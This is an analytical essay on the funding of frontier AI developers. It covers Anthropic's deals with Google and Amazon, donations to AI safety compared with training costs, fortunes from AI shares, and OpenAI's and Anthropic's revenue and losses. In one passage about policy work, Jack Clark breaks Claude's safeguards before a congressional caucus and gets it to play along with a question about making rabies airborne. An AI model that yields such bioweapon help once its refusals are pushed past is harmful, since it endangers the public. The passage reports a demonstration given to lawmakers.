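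Investors' expectations give a company a reason to have a believable plan for a product. How soon the company has to carry out that plan depends on how patient the investors are and how much money it needs from them.

Only the claim about influence gives a safety reason to sell Claude apart from the money it raises. If that claim is true, Anthropic should have sold Claude even if a donor had offered to pay for everything. Otherwise, selling Claude is a drawback that the company accepts in return for compute.

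### Google's and Amazon's money

Google invested in Anthropic before Claude was on sale. It paid $300 million for a 10% stake in late 2022, according to Jackson (2024), in *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*. That implies a value of about $3 billion for a company with no product. With the $704 million from its first two rounds, Anthropic raised about $1 billion before the launch, so investors were willing to fund it for quite a while on the prospect of a product.

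Anthropic was already turning to a cloud company before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined Google's deal with Anthropic as a possible merger. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the companies signed the first version of a letter setting out some of Google's rights in October 2022, when FTX still seemed solvent. The bankruptcy may have made Google's money more urgent, but it can't have been why Anthropic first sought it.

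Amazon followed in September 2023. The table compares the two deals as of 2024. It draws on the CMA's decision on Google, the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), and, for the amounts from Google, Jackson.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $300 million in late 2022; up to $2 billion more agreed in 2023 | $1.25 billion in September 2023; $2.75 billion in March 2024 |
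| What it received | Non-voting shares, and loans that can convert into them | Loans that can convert into non-voting shares |
| Say in the business | Right to consult and advise on significant issues; no board seat | Right to consult, advise and raise concerns on significant issues |
| Compute | Supplies Anthropic, not exclusively | Main cloud provider, not exclusively; Anthropic uses Amazon's own chips |
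| Sale of Claude | Through Google's cloud | Through Amazon's cloud, including future models; Amazon may use Claude in its own services |

Amazon's loans had reached $8 billion by 2025 and were converting into non-voting shares in 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic got better terms than OpenAI did in 2019, when OpenAI accepted Microsoft as its only cloud provider and gave Microsoft a veto over some decisions. Anthropic had two large suppliers that competed with each other, and neither had voting rights in the company.

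The CMA concluded that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that counts under British merger law. This finding is fairly good evidence, because the CMA had read many internal documents from both companies. It did not decide whether Amazon had gained such influence. It had no power to take that case further, because Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million and Amazon and Anthropic's combined market share was below 25%.

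The limits on voting were still in place in 2026, when Anthropic's prospectus described a class of shares with no ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". These shares generally gain votes only when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that contracts published with the prospectus also cap Amazon's stake at 12%. Google's stake was roughly 14%, according to court documents cited by Fortune (2026).

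In 2024 Anthropic said that none of its partnerships or investors diminished the independence of its governance, as ABC News' *Google's partnership with AI startup Anthropic faces scrutiny from UK competition watchdog* reported. That seems right about votes and board seats, but an investor has influence even without a vote if the company will need its money again. Amodei later made this point about possible Gulf investors, writing that the implicit promise of future investment could give them "some soft power".

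### How much of the money came back as cloud spending

Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic and sold it computing. Anthropic committed to buying a certain amount from Google, but the CMA redacted that amount, along with the share of Anthropic's compute that each company supplied in 2023.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. By the end of that year, the company had received at least $1.55 billion from Amazon and Google. Even if all of that compute spending went to the two companies, they had got back roughly 28% of their money at most. They presumably expected to get back the rest, and more, later. By October 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

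On the facts given so far, a research-only developer could have signed similar deals. It would also have bought a lot of compute, and a cloud company can profit from those purchases whether or not the models are released to the public.

Such a developer could not have agreed to the rest of the Amazon deal, in which Anthropic made a long-term commitment to give Amazon's cloud customers access to future generations of its models. After that, Anthropic could no longer decide entirely on its own to keep a new model for research, although it presumably kept some say over when to release new models. Google's early money seems to have come with fewer conditions of this kind, since the distribution agreement that the CMA cites dates only from March 2024.

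Later contracts tied funding more directly to sales. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which are secret. To get investments of that size, Anthropic now has to show that it has paying customers as well as a promising model.

### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its argument about influence the "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan in November 2026 that the company wanted to show that a developer could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

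The mechanism is ordinary competition. Anthropic sells a model that is safer in some way, some customers prefer it for that reason, and rivals adopt the same measure to avoid losing business, which improves the whole industry. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

Rivals can learn from a laboratory even if it sells nothing, as they could from the research Anthropic published before it had a product. Selling a model adds the threat that rivals will lose customers to it, but that threat pushes them toward safety only if customers care about safety and can tell which model is safer.

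At launch, Anthropic reported that its first customers found Claude much less likely to produce harmful outputs. But in the testimonials it printed, they mostly praised the writing, the conversation and the quality of the answers. DuckDuckGo mentioned its privacy requirements, and AssemblyAI mentioned Anthropic's "commitment to AI integrity". Testimonials are advertising, so they may be weak evidence of why anyone signed up. Still, these customers seem to have chosen Claude mainly because it was useful, and rivals already had good reason to compete on usefulness.

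Anthropic needed customers even less to influence governments. Jack Clark, the co-founder who led its policy team, described the team's work in a comment on Anthropic's essay on the forum LessWrong. He had testified in the Senate in 2022, before the company sold anything. He had also shown Claude to the AI caucus in Congress and broken its safeguards in front of them, getting it to play along when he asked how to make rabies airborne. Both depended on expertise, and the demonstration also required a capable model, but neither depended on revenue.

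Clark saw policymakers' interest jump after ChatGPT came out. That fits CA23's claim that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, since officials listen to companies whose products their voters use. The jump also fits a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT made officials curious about AI and they called anyone who understood it.

To put any pressure on rivals, Anthropic also needed models good enough to take their customers. This made it harder for the company to deliberately stay behind them.

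### The objection that Claude would feed a race

On the Effective Altruism Forum, an early commenter on Anthropic's essay asked what purpose the public release of Claude served, since it seemed only to intensify an arms race. If the reason was to fund safety research, the commenter thought that was "worth saying explicitly". Another reader found the funding explanation surprising, given how much money Anthropic seemed to have. Someone pointed out in reply that the limited release had come about two months after FTX went bankrupt.

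On LessWrong, a reader of Anthropic's essay acknowledged that large models are expensive and that releases and deals with companies like Google seem necessary to fund them. The reader still thought OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that talked most about safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other.

In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that staff on average gave roughly equal odds to the essay's three scenarios, in which making AI safe turns out to be easy, hard or almost impossible. The employee called a chance of about a third for the worst case "absolutely terrifying". Other readers asked why a company that believed this was scaling up at all.

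Some thought Anthropic deserved credit for waiting, since it could have released Claude before ChatGPT and probably gained a lot of investment and attention. One reader doubted that waiting had achieved much and guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about Claude. Nothing in the discussion confirms this guess, but rivals may learn what is possible even when a developer keeps its model private.

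Claude's launch probably did little to speed up the AI race, because ChatGPT was already famous and GPT-4 took most of the attention that day. The worry about speeding up the race is more convincing for the years that followed, when each new Claude gave OpenAI and Google another model to beat. Anthropic was planning for that kind of competition when it pitched Claude-Next.

The request for openness also seems fair. Daniela Amodei had mentioned possible product revenue in a 2022 interview, so the funding motive was not exactly a secret. But many readers of the essay were deciding whether to trust Anthropic or work for it. The essay carefully explained why the company trained large models, but included only one sentence, about the narrowing gap with public models, on why it had begun to release them.

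### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years believed it had a policy of training models at or near the frontier for its own research but releasing only those that were no better than what rivals already offered. Such a policy would have limited the company's part in any race.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, said publicly that he had understood this to be Anthropic's policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled getting the same impression from a long conversation with Dario Amodei in late October 2022. A critic of the company has reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, also came away believing it.

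Gwern wrote his account after others had described theirs, which may have influenced his memory. A comment on Anthropic's essay from the time of the launch is harder to dismiss, because nobody was yet arguing about a broken promise. The commenter had recently heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field, so that its research was relevant, "but not at the actual front", to avoid accelerating a race.

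Anthropic was more guarded in its own writing. In the March 2023 essay, it said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities, but it didn't promise to release only second-best models. It called Claude "state-of-the-art" in its launch announcement, and investors who saw the pitch deck that spring would have expected the company to aim for the lead.

Anthropic's releases fit the supposed policy for the first year. Claude 2 (2023) could process longer documents than most rivals, but Gwern judged it substantially weaker than GPT-4.

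In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3. The company said that Opus, the largest version, outperformed its peers on most of the common tests of AI ability and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also wrote about pushing the boundaries of what AI could do. People who thought they had been promised something else began to discuss publicly what they had been told.

Amazon invested another $2.75 billion in the same month. By then Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to release a leading model, though the timing doesn't show that Amazon demanded one.

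Anthropic's staff gave different answers. Some told a LessWrong writer that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been what the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, wrote in March 2024 that Anthropic used to decide case by case when a release was wise, but would now "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP", the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety conditions it had published in September 2023. This differs from a commitment to stay behind, because a company can meet safety conditions and still release the most capable model in the world.

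In 2022 and early 2023, Amodei and some of his staff probably described staying slightly behind as their plan. Too many people remember it to dismiss, and at least one wrote it down at the time. The evidence that they made a firm promise is weaker. No contract or public statement contains one, and a listener could easily have mistaken a current intention for a commitment. The LessWrong writer thought that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, because Anthropic was raising huge sums to build something it called dangerous. If the plan changed, the company could have told the people who had relied on it. Hubinger's comment is the closest thing to such an announcement in the public record of the dispute.

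The plan was also expensive for a company that had to earn money. Anthropic would have paid for frontier training runs and then sold a weaker model to customers who could switch to OpenAI. It could afford that in 2022, when its investors weren't yet waiting for revenue. After the deals with Google and Amazon, it would have lost sales every month it kept a better model private.

By November 2026, CA23 thought Anthropic's actions showed nearly the opposite plan. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and then intends to pause and use its lead for safety research. That plan works only if Anthropic is ahead when it pauses, and CA23 expected the lead to be less than a month.

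## Donations compared with training costs, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to investors and customers partly because they believed donors could not pay for frontier models. Several funders publish their grants, so this belief can be partly tested by comparing the grant totals with the cost of a training run in the same year. The totals can also be compared with the donors' wealth, since people rarely give all they could.

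### What donors gave

The table's figures up to 2024 come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong last updated in January 2025. The post covers work on the risks of very advanced AI, including human extinction, but not problems such as privacy and disinformation. Figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2026 column combines funders' plans with guesses from the bulletin.

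| Millions of dollars | 2017–2021, yearly average | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 48 | 48 | 46 | 64 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 3 | 7 | 30 | 13 | 35 | 30 |
| FTX Future Fund | | 32 | | | | |
| Schmidt Sciences | | | | | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | | | | | 0 | 250 |
| Other private funders | 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 109 | 480 |
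| Private total (rounded) | 52 | 88 | 80 | 88 | 554 | 1,780 |
| US National Science Foundation, not in total | | | 10 | 10 | no count | no count |

The early donation figures are rough. The overview puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving since 2017 at $336 million. If that total runs through 2023, it works out at $48 million a year for 2017 to 2022, though single large grants probably made some years much higher than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, began only in 2019. Some grants are also counted twice because funders give to each other.

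Part of the increase between 2024 and 2025 comes from a change in definition, because the bulletin includes every public grant from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, a broader category than the overview's. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, covering technical research, security and efforts to bring people into the field. The foundation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million and $157 million for technical research alone. The foundation's total for 2024 is therefore $46 million, $64 million or $168 million, depending on the definition, and the totals for earlier years may be too low by a factor of about two.

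The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and gave about $32 million to AI safety by August. It closed when FTX went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return the money. The field also lost the potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year it had expected for AI safety and related causes.

Governments gave little for this purpose. The National Science Foundation spends about $1 billion a year on computer science, but its programme for 2023 and 2024 was worth $20 million, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on AI models, but that money was for communication about risks, international coordination and regulation, so it shouldn't be counted with research grants.

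AI companies also paid for safety research. The overview estimates that replacing the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, with nonprofits would have cost about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). That was a substantial addition to the $80 million from donors in 2023.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

The clearest example of a safety-minded foundation funding a frontier developer is Open Philanthropy's March 2017 recommendation of $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI could spend the money on anything. In return, Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member oversaw its safety and governance work.

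OpenAI had asked the foundation about funding for safety research, and the foundation proposed the larger grant. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, employed leading researchers and were advancing the field. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

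The foundation said the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on what the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, policy analysis and good basic research. The one real disagreement was that OpenAI had launched with a promise to spread AI widely, while the foundation thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret.

The foundation also had personal ties to OpenAI, which it disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

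Hoffman (2017) soon criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculating that it was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman doubted that the money meant much to OpenAI and concluded that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement. For comparison, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a much older safety group, received a three-year grant of $3.75 million that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

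Hoffman's doubt looks weaker now, though it made sense while OpenAI appeared to have a billion dollars in pledges. By November 2017 OpenAI had received at most about $64 million in donations, so the first $10 million instalment, if it had arrived by then, made up at least 15% of the total. Each instalment would also have bought most of the 5,000 processors that Ilya Sutskever wanted that summer.

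Later debate has mostly been about whether the grant did harm. Critics hold that OpenAI sped up AI development, leaving less time to prepare for it, and that the foundation helped. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant said that Sam Altman had been relaxed at the time about whether the foundation joined. On this account, OpenAI would have existed without the foundation. The participant also said that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that one board member's influence is hard to establish.

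Karnofsky was still on the board when OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, but the public record doesn't show whether he had any part in the company's protections for the mission. The grant is therefore poor evidence of what a donor can achieve with a board seat. It is better evidence that a foundation would pay for general AI research, including the computers, when it thought the developer was important enough.

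### How many training runs the money would have bought

Dividing a year's giving by Epoch AI's estimate for one well-known final training run gives a crude measure of what donors could afford. (Epoch AI is itself a Coefficient Giving grantee, with a recent renewal of $68 million over three years.)

| Year | Giving | Training run | Estimated cost | Runs that the giving would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
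| 2017 | At least $34 million committed | AlphaGo Zero | $600,000 | At least 56 |
| 2020 | About $52 million | GPT-3 | $2 million | 26 |
| 2023 | $80 million | GPT-4 | $40 million | 2 |
| 2025 | $554 million | Grok 4 | $500 million | 1.1 |

The 2017 figure is the sum of the grants to OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both grants ran for three years, and a single year's instalments would have paid for about 19 training runs. The 2020 figure uses the average for 2017 to 2021, but even a quarter of that average would have paid for GPT-3's final training run six times.

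Donors' buying power thus fell about fiftyfold in eight years, although they were giving much more. It may have stopped falling since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds, from Epoch AI's data to July 2026, that the most expensive known training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which is still about what Grok 4's cost. The $1.8 billion in donations expected for 2026 would pay for between three and four such runs. But some undisclosed runs have probably cost more. If costs kept multiplying by 2.4 to 3.5 each year after Grok 4, a run in mid-2026 cost between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion, and the year's donations would pay for one, or perhaps one and a half.

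According to Coefficient Giving's own figures, its AI safety commitments are also on course to grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2024 and 2026. That matches the long-run growth in training costs and is surprisingly fast for a foundation.

For most of this period, donors could have paid for a frontier model's final training run, but that run is only part of the work. Cottier and colleagues estimate the hardware cost of development, including experiments and failed attempts but not salaries, at $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. Donors gave about 13 times the GPT-3 figure in 2020 and slightly less than the GPT-4 figure in 2023.

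A whole research programme costs even more. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Donations to AI safety equalled 2% of that, or 4% if Coefficient Giving's own wider figure is right. All the donations expected for 2026 would cover about sixteen days of Anthropic's compute bill at that year's third-quarter rate, though much of that bill is for serving customers.

All these comparisons also assume that donors would have stopped funding everything else, including university research, training programmes for new researchers and independent tests of the companies' models. Many donors would have thought that a bad trade even when they could afford it.

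### What the donors owned

Donations are a poor measure of what donors could have given. The overview put the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, at over $12 billion and Tallinn's at about $900 million. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023 came to about 0.4% of Moskovitz's fortune. The hardware cost of developing GPT-4 would have been less than 1% of it, and buying the chips outright for about $800 million would have taken roughly 7%.

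Moskovitz could therefore have paid for a frontier model alone in 2023, but funding a frontier developer every year would have been much harder. OpenAI's research compute for 2024 alone would have taken over 40% of his fortune, and most fortunes of this kind consist of shares, which lose value if the owner tries to sell them all at once. A very committed billionaire might have kept a charity at the frontier until about 2024 or 2025. After that, the charity would have needed several such billionaires or a government.

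Open Philanthropy had reasons for giving less than it could. AI safety was about 12% of its total giving, with the rest going to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. It was often reluctant to supply a large share of any one organisation's budget, and was comfortable with the OpenAI grant partly because OpenAI had other backers. For years it also thought the field lacked people and clear plans more than money. As late as 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was limited mainly by staff time.

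When rich people who worried about AI paid for large training runs, they mostly did so by buying shares. Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment in Anthropic was nearly sixteen times what his Future Fund gave to AI safety in the same year. Investing made sense because a successful investment, unlike a gift, returns money that the donor can give away again.

The donation totals are weak evidence of how much philanthropy could have provided. After 2019 no leading safety-motivated developer was relying on gifts, so nobody with a good chance of reaching the frontier was asking donors for a billion dollars. Some might have agreed, but donors' unpaid pledges to OpenAI suggest that a developer would have been unwise to count on it.

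### Fortunes made from AI

By late 2026 the shares of the AI companies themselves had become the largest potential source of money for AI safety.

| Source | Approximate value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Charity's own assets, almost all tied to OpenAI's shares |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the listing price | Not legally binding |
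| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on 23 November 2026 | Owned by Anthropic; no timetable for paying out |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion on 23 November 2026 | Mostly locked up until spring 2027 |

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that once struggled to raise money, gained far more from selling AI than from donations. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), it held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. Together, these holdings were worth more than 1,200 times what donors had given OpenAI by early 2024.

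The OpenAI Foundation has spent little of its holdings so far. It gave about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its holdings. Since then it has approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. The *AI safety funder bulletin* guesses that about a quarter of the foundation's planned $1 billion for 2026 will go to its AI resilience programme, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Only part of that programme would have counted as AI safety in earlier years.

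Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, citing his worry that wealth could become so concentrated that it "will break society". The company's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell most of their stock. They would lose little control by giving the shares away. A founder who keeps just 2% of the ordinary shares held at the listing still helps direct the special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

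The company has separately put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into its Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion more at early trading prices, and Anthropic matches their gifts with up to three shares for each share given.

These sources total about $423 billion, though the valuations are from different dates and nobody could sell that much stock at those prices. A 5% annual payout would give donors about $21 billion a year, twelve times the AI safety giving expected for 2026. Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year that autumn. Even so, $21 billion would be enough for a very large research-only developer, if the people who control the money wanted to fund one.

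### Whether these donors would fund a rival

People who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI have a financial reason not to fund a competitor. That reason is weaker if the competitor sells nothing, because it would take no customers. But it would still compete for researchers and chips, and it might publish methods that other companies could use or find evidence that persuades governments to restrict the whole industry.

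Some donors with a financial interest in AI companies have already acted against it. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, yet the priorities listed for his giving include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving together, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). This removes their personal gain but not the whole conflict of interest, because the nonprofit will presumably have more to give if Anthropic does well.

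Coefficient Giving also funds people who scrutinise the companies. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. Coefficient Giving encourages staff at frontier companies to leave and start safety projects, and it tells grantees to ask for bigger compute budgets. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. That is four times the estimated cost of GPT-4's final training run and about a third of Grok 4's. But none of the large grants Coefficient Giving described in 2026 was for training a frontier model.

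Anthropic's founders seem less likely to fund noncommercial AI development, since donors who still believe in the company's commercial strategy have little reason to do so. Amodei's essay ties the pledge to AI's economic effects. The Public Benefit Fund may support nonprofits or send money directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic's separate commitments so far include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs.

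Giving by Anthropic's employees is harder to predict, because 5,300 people can each choose a cause. Nonprofits hoping for their money work on everything from global health to animal welfare. Some employees may well want to pay for research that their employer won't do.

The difficulty is more direct for the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Any frontier rival it funded would compete with a company it is responsible for. It could sell shares to pay for the rival, but that would reduce its stake in OpenAI. Its directors could perhaps justify funding a rival if they decided that OpenAI was no longer serving the mission, but they would presumably try to change OpenAI first.

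All this money also depends on the share price. Canelakes calculates that Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, lost $12 billion between 19 and 23 November, nearly seven times the AI safety giving expected for 2026. A non-commercial developer would be most useful when falling revenue was pushing the companies to cut corners, but donors who hold their shares would have the least to give then.

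## Who paid for training from 2019 to 2025: investors, cloud companies or customers

Investors, including the cloud companies that sold the compute, provided most of the money for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models up to the end of 2025. OpenAI had customers from 2020 and Anthropic from 2023, but neither company's revenue covered its compute bill in any year with usable figures for both. Revenue still mattered a great deal, because it helped persuade investors to make up the difference.

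### ChatGPT and the first large revenues

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its sales were tiny compared with what its investors had put in. ChatGPT gave it a product to sell to the general public, and revenue reached $3.7 billion in 2024. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monthly revenue first exceeded $1 billion in July 2025. By that December, ChatGPT had close to 900 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing.

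Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which bring in about 85% of its revenue, according to the investment firm InterCapital.

OpenAI is privately held and does not publish full accounts, so its revenue and losses below come from audited documents leaked to the writer Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times (Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). Anthropic's revenue comes from its 2026 prospectus, as reported by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Its operating losses and compute spending for 2024 and 2025 come from a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw, summarised by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The other compute figures are Epoch AI estimates.

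| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Compute | Operating loss | Status of revenue and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | About 7 | 8.8 | Leaked, audited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | About 17 | 20.9 | Leaked, audited |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 0.04 | 0.4 | | Official revenue |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 3.0 | Official revenue; loss from leaked draft |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | Official revenue; loss from leaked draft |

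News reports often put the 2025 losses much higher, at $38.5 billion for OpenAI and $42 billion for Anthropic. Most of the difference is an accounting charge. Both companies had raised money through instruments that can turn into shares. As the companies became more valuable, so did these instruments, and the accounts record that increase as a loss. Neither company paid out cash for this charge, so the operating loss better reflects what investors had to cover.

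### What customers covered

OpenAI's accounts divide its 2025 costs into $7.5 billion for delivering its products, $5.7 billion for sales and marketing, $1.6 billion for administration and $19.2 billion for research and development. The first three add up to $14.8 billion, $1.7 billion more than customers paid. In 2024 the same three costs exceeded revenue by about $1 billion.

By this calculation, investors paid for all $27 billion of OpenAI's research over the two years and for $2.7 billion of its other costs. Money is interchangeable, so one could also say that customers paid for some of the research while investors paid for the marketing, but investors covered the same total either way. Some of the marketing spending was also optional. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counts the computing for free users as a marketing cost, and OpenAI could have served fewer of them if it had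 wanted a profit sooner.

The accounts also show roughly how much capital OpenAI needed. Its operating losses for 2024 and 2025 total $29.7 billion, and it ended 2025 with nearly $25 billion in cash. About $6 billion of its 2025 costs was pay in shares, which used no cash, and it still owed Microsoft $3.6 billion. That leaves roughly $40 billion to $45 billion that must have come from outside, though some of it may have arrived before 2024, since Microsoft made its $10 billion deal before then.

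Parekh reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, $110.8 billion of it in the first half of that year. That implies it had raised about $30 billion by the end of 2025. It still held $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at that point, so it had spent about $10 billion of investors' money. Customers had paid it $5 billion since 2023, which covered roughly a third of everything it had spent since its founding.

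The amount customers paid Anthropic for every dollar it spent on compute rose from about 40 cents in the first quarter of 2025 to just under 70 cents in the last quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

### Where OpenAI's compute went

Not all of this compute went to training models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, including training, and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September. According to press reports, they listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and added the $3 billion for training. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, research compute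 would total $6 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. GPT-4.5's was the most expensive, and the estimate depends on the three uncertain numbers below. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

| GPT-4.5's final training run | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
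| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |
| Cost if all three are low or all three are high | $130 million | $1.2 billion |

The three numbers are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and AIgazine reports a central figure of $400 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations in each training run and converted it into a price. These estimates also have wide ranges, with GPT-4o's at 10 to 50 trillion trillion operations. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million. Even at twice that cost, they would have taken only a fifth of the research compute.

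The investor documents used projections for the last quarter of 2024, and they presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. The leaked accounts, which came later, fit the estimate reasonably well. They show $7.8 billion of research and development spending in 2024, which leaves $2.8 billion for salaries and other costs after subtracting $5 billion for compute.

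Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research compute and $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, so research fell from about three-quarters of its compute spending to about half. Paying users accounted for around $4.5 billion of the inference spending and free users for around $4 billion. Serving free users therefore cost about as much as eight final training runs at Grok 4's price.

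### Amodei's case that each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei has argued that yearly accounts make AI companies look less healthy than they are. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025, he suggested treating each model as a separate business. His example, quoted in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, is a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. The model makes money, but the company may still report a loss for 2024 because it is training a much more expensive successor.

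The table extends the example to three models, each of which costs ten times as much to train as the last and earns twice its training cost the following year. For now, the table leaves out the cost of running the models.

| Year | Model in training | Training cost | Revenue from the previous model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A | $100 million | None | −$100 million |
| 2024 | B | $1 billion | $200 million | −$800 million |
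| 2025 | C | $10 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026 | None | None | $20 billion | +$20 billion |

Each model earns twice what it cost, but the company's losses grow until it stops training new ones. The company could also become profitable while still training: if the next model also cost $10 billion, it would make a $10 billion profit in 2026.

Even if Amodei is right, customers in this example do not pay for most of the training. From 2023 to 2025 the company spends $11.1 billion on training and earns $2.2 billion, so investors must supply the remaining $8.9 billion. If a model earns *r* times its training cost and the next one costs *g* times as much to train, customers pay for *r*/*g* of the next model. Here that is 2/10, or 20%. If training costs grew by only 2.4 to 3.5 times between models, which is the yearly growth Epoch AI estimates, customers would pay for 57% to 83%. The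 company can do without investors only when *r* is at least as large as *g*.

The claim that each model earns back its own cost also depends on generous assumptions. The next table shows the effect of changing them one at a time for model A.

| Assumption | Money earned | Money spent on the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's example | $200 million | $100 million | +$100 million |
| Prices halve after six months | $150 million | $100 million | +$50 million |
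| A better model replaces it after four months | $67 million | $100 million | −$33 million |
| Running it takes 70% of revenue | $60 million | $100 million | −$40 million |
| The $100 million covers only the final run, a tenth of research compute | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |

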